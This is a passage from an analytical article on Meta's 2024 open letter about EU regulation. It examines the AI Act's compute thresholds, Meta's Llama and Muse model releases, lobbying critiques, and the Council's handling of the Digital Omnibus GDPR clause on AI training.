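That is nearly four times the threshold, and Meta released the model in the EU in July 2024. The multimodal models it withheld were smaller. The largest in Llama 3.2 had 90 billion parameters, and with about 15 trillion tokens the same sum gives 8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. For Llama 4, the sum should include only the 17 billion parameters active for any one token. Stanford CRFM lists 40 trillion tokens for the Scout model and 22 trillion for Maverick, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴. Meta also used a much larger model, Behemoth, in training them, and counting part of that work would raise the totals. On these figures, the model Meta released in the EU was more exposed to the Act's heavier duties than the ones it withheld.

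Zuckerberg and Ek's complaint in the op-ed about "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" describes the threshold fairly well. The duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, whether or not it has been shown to hurt anyone. Computing power is also a crude guide to danger, since a small model trained with the help of a larger one can be very capable. Draghi also criticised the threshold.

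The case for acting early is strongest for open-weight models. If someone discovers that a closed model helps people build weapons, its developer can block those requests within hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't do this for the copies other people hold, so testing has to come before release to be of much use. The Act does not require developers to get permission for a release, and they can contest the presumption of systemic risk. These duties did not yet apply when Zuckerberg and Ek were writing. They took effect in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Act did not keep any Llama model out of Europe in 2024, though Meta may have been anticipating the later duties.

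Meta's objections became more specific after the Commission had experts draft a Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet these duties. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels on 4 February 2025. He said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025).

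In July Meta refused to sign the final version of the code. PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission's AI Code of Practice, Citing 'Overreach'* quotes Kaplan as writing that it created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the companies building on them. Mistral, which also publishes open-weight models, signed the code. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

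### Meta's move to closed models

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing the weights, so neither European nor American developers could download it. EU privacy law is a poor explanation for a decision that applied everywhere. The rivals Meta was trying to catch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also generally do not publish the weights of their best models.

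Meta partly reversed course on 10 August by releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. It had trained them to learn from the larger, closed Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In a 6,500-word essay published with the release, Zuckerberg argued that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in access to training data, and that policy should remove the barriers. He addressed this essay to Washington, having made a similar complaint to Brussels in 2024.

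On 2 September Meta released a more capable version, Muse Spark 1.3, but had not decided whether to publish its weights. Meta still intended to publish the weights of version 1.2, according to Constantin. If either model counts as a systemic risk, Meta would have the same duties under the AI Act whether or not it published the weights.

The Berlin start-up still has no licence for multimodal Llama. The restriction in Meta's FAQ covers three Llama generations and does not mention Glimmer. The start-up can get other open-weight models from Mistral or from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Since early 2025, DeepSeek has published its main models under the permissive MIT licence, which does not exclude Europeans.

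## Was the letter lobbying, and did it work?

The letter was plainly lobbying in the sense that it was an organised attempt to change policy. There is good but incomplete evidence that it was also lobbying in a second sense, that of presenting Meta's private interest as Europe's public interest. Neither point would make the letter's argument false, which is a third thing people can mean by calling it lobbying.

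### Meta's interest and the other signatories'

The letter was lobbying in the ordinary sense, which is legal and common. Meta coordinated it, and the signatories used a website and newspaper advertisements to ask policymakers for particular decisions. noyb was also trying to change what regulators did, though through formal complaints.

At the time, heise online wrote that Meta appeared to have largely driven the letter. A week after the letter was published, GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* pointed out that open and multimodal models were both priorities of Meta.

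*Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* describes its signatories as "a group of companies, researchers and institutions integral to Europe". It does not mention Meta's paused training or its withheld multimodal models, both of which Zuckerberg and Ek mention in their op-ed. Someone who saw only the Financial Times advertisement could easily have mistaken Meta's dispute with its regulators for a problem that all 49 signatories had run into. Still, Meta's involvement was public, because Zuckerberg signed for the company.

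Of the companies that build the most capable AI models, only Meta signed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had to follow the same law, and the DPC had just opened an inquiry into one of Google's models. Their absence is weak evidence, because a company may agree with a rival without wanting to join its campaign. But the signatories also didn't name any two contradictory decisions, and companies with first-hand experience of such conflicts could presumably have done so.

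Meyer asked Ericsson, one of the largest European companies on the list, what problems it was having with Europe's regulation of AI. Ericsson declined to comment on any and pointed instead to a LinkedIn post in which its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, wrote that Europe was "barely at crawling pace" while the United States, China and India were sprinting ahead. Meyer concluded that some signatories were worried more about Europe's competitiveness than about their own operations. That is a legitimate reason to sign, but it means the 49 signatures don't show that all 49 signatories had experienced the same harm.

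EssilorLuxottica had a more concrete interest because it owns Ray-Ban, the brand of smart glasses in which Meta wanted to use its multimodal models. The think tanks and campaign groups agreed with Meta, but that is not evidence that Meta paid them.

Many signatories also had reasons of their own. A start-up that can adapt a free model does not have to pay to train one or to use a closed one, and a researcher can study a downloaded model in ways that a company's online service does not allow. Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that businesses in all sectors would welcome a reliable legal framework because they need certainty before they invest. Meta's own decision to withhold its models gave European start-ups more reason to want the dispute settled quickly, whether or not they thought Meta was right about Facebook posts.

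None of this shows whether the argument was sound. The claim that data protection authorities disagreed in 2024 can be checked against what they wrote and did, and Schrems, Meta's most persistent opponent, accepted it. Motive matters more when a claim rests on the word of an interested party. The warning that Europeans would miss out on multimodal models was partly such a claim, because Meta could make it come true for its own models. Meta did so six days later with the licence for Llama 3.2, so the signatories were partly passing on Meta's terms and partly making a forecast.

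### The analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, made a detailed version of the charge in January 2026, sixteen months after the letter. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) is about the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The letter has only a small part in it. The groups link to the letter's website when they complain of a "one-sided lobbying message" that data protection holds back growth and innovation.

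They compared the Commission's wording with the requests of technology companies and trade associations. The two match closely on AI training. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, had called it "crucial to reaffirm the role of legitimate interest" and wanted more than the EDPB's non-binding opinion. DigitalEurope, another association, also wanted stronger recognition of legitimate interest for developing AI models. The Commission then proposed an article that would provide it. The comparison shows that the industry got a proposal it wanted, but the title's claim that Big Tech "shaped" the package needs evidence about how officials came to write it.

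The groups also put the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. They cite an earlier study by Corporate Europe Observatory for these figures but do not explain how they were calculated. The total covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show what Meta spent on the letter.

Their evidence on meetings is more specific. Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous term. It met four of them in one week in December 2025, and the Omnibus came up in most of those meetings. This shows that Meta was lobbying Parliament on the Omnibus soon after the Commission published it. Without figures for Meta's meetings with other parties, we can't tell how far it favoured the far right.

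The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects companies' responses to such allegations, invited the companies and associations named in the analysis to reply, but Meta, Google and Microsoft did not. In February, Corporate Europe Observatory published a second report, about lobbying against a different proposal, the Digital Fairness Act. DigitalEurope and several others rejected claims in it. The report also named Spotify and the Consumer Choice Center Europe, which both had representatives among the letter's signatories, but neither responded.

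### What Article 88c would change

Article 88c, which the Commission proposed adding to the GDPR, is the part of the Omnibus closest to what the letter asked for. Under it, a company could rely on legitimate interest when it needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system. The two campaign groups quote that provision and note that people could still opt out, but they do not mention that a company would still have to show that it needed the data and that its interest outweighed people's rights. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the proposal kept both tests and added an unconditional right to object.

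Article 88c would therefore settle little about the photo of the man in the hospital bed. Meta could cite it as proof that developing a chatbot is a legitimate interest, which the EDPB had already said was possible. Meta would still have to justify using a photo that the man hadn't posted himself.

A companion amendment could make more difference to him. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, it would create an exception for health data and other sensitive information in AI training sets. A company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could leave the data in but would have to prevent the model from revealing it. The exception would remove the obstacle that a literal reading of the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling creates for data collected in bulk, although the signatories had not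 mentioned sensitive data in the letter.

The EDPB assessed the package on 11 February 2026 in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) saw no need for a specific provision on legitimate interest, because the EDPB's December 2024 opinion already allowed companies to rely on it in some cases. Supporters of the article could reply that an opinion is easier to depart from than a law. Still, the regulators' objection suggests that the article would change the law less than its supporters or critics implied.

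### Deletion and return

The Commission can only propose a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help.

A Council compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that governments were taking an explicit stance against it. The rejection lasted six months.

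The idea started to come back on 21 May, when a new draft stated that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest (Tar and Newman, 2026, *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*). The statement was in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Courts can use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals are not binding in the way articles are. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observed that much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

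Industry wanted the article back, and the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), sent in September, called its removal "one of the most consequential departures" from the Commission's proposal. The letter warned that a recital would leave room for different interpretations in different member states, the same complaint the 2024 letter had made. By 21 September, Schrems was warning in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations".

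Governments disagreed about the clause until the end. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for more changes to the Commission's package. Germany pushed hardest, and delayed a vote so that it could propose exempting some companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

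On 21 October the Council of the EU announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It put the AI clause back in the body of the law, renumbered as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. noyb wrote that the AI clause had passed with Germany's support. Both may be right, since Germany's reported objections to the package were about cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

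noyb's account of the clause itself is harder to accept. It said that using personal data for AI would "automatically" become lawful and called this a "digital expropriation". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because that is part of the legal ground the clause refers to. The Council also specified that safeguards and the right to object apply to any use of personal data for AI, whatever its legal ground.

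noyb has a better point about those safeguards. They refer to duties and rights that are already in the GDPR and would apply anyway. The existing right to object, as noyb describes it, covers only specific cases, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional one. If noyb is right about this, the Council restored the clause the industry wanted and offered people less in return than the Commission had.

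Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its negotiators presented a first draft on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. The two lead negotiators hold very different positions. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, says there can be no compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive.

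Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right group, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She used to be Meta's head of EU affairs, but her position only partly matches the company's. She would prefer European companies to use the data, and wants to include data in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

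National leaders asked in March for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). This package will miss that deadline because Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. For now, the GDPR contains no article on AI training.

### Whether the letter made the difference

Meta got the practical result it wanted without any change in the law, since it began training on Europeans' posts six months before the Commission proposed Article 88c. The letter may have added to the pressure on the EDPB to issue an opinion quickly, but the DPC had already requested one.

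Article 88c also differs in some ways from what the signatories requested. They asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions", as RTÉ quoted them, and wanted regulators to interpret the existing GDPR differently. The Commission proposed to amend the GDPR, and Article 88c would not require regulators to decide anything faster. CCIA's request was much closer to the Commission's proposal.

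Even identical wording would not prove that one text led to the other. A Commission official who had never heard of the letter and wanted only to turn the EDPB's guidance into law could have written much the same article. The Draghi report, which criticised data rules, is another possible source.

Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, offered an explanation of this kind at a hearing in Parliament. According to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, Nikolay said that the Commission had consulted for months, listened to the concerns of European businesses and acted partly because of Draghi. The Commission has an obvious reason to prefer this account to one in which it gave in to American companies. The account also leaves room for the letter's influence. Meta had made its case look like a concern of European businesses by recruiting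 SAP, Ericsson and Spotify, and officials who listened to those businesses may have been hearing Meta's case as well.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that almost every technology company and trade association pressed the Commission and governments on AI training. If so, industry lobbying as a whole may well have mattered, but the Commission would probably have received the same demand even if Meta had not organised the letter.

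Stronger evidence would be a draft that changed after a meeting, or an internal note in which an official cited the letter as a reason. Elsewhere in their analysis, the two groups recognise that companies can gain from a change they did not bring about. They attribute a proposed loosening of the rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers, but note that technology companies would benefit too.

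The sequence of events is clearer for the clause's return in the Council, where governments restored it within weeks of the industry's request. But they had started moving back towards it in May, and in July Ireland took over chairing the Council's negotiations. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of most of the large American AI companies, as noyb pointed out, so it had economic reasons to favour the clause. Industry pressure may have swayed the decision in September, or the presidency may have already made up its mind by then.
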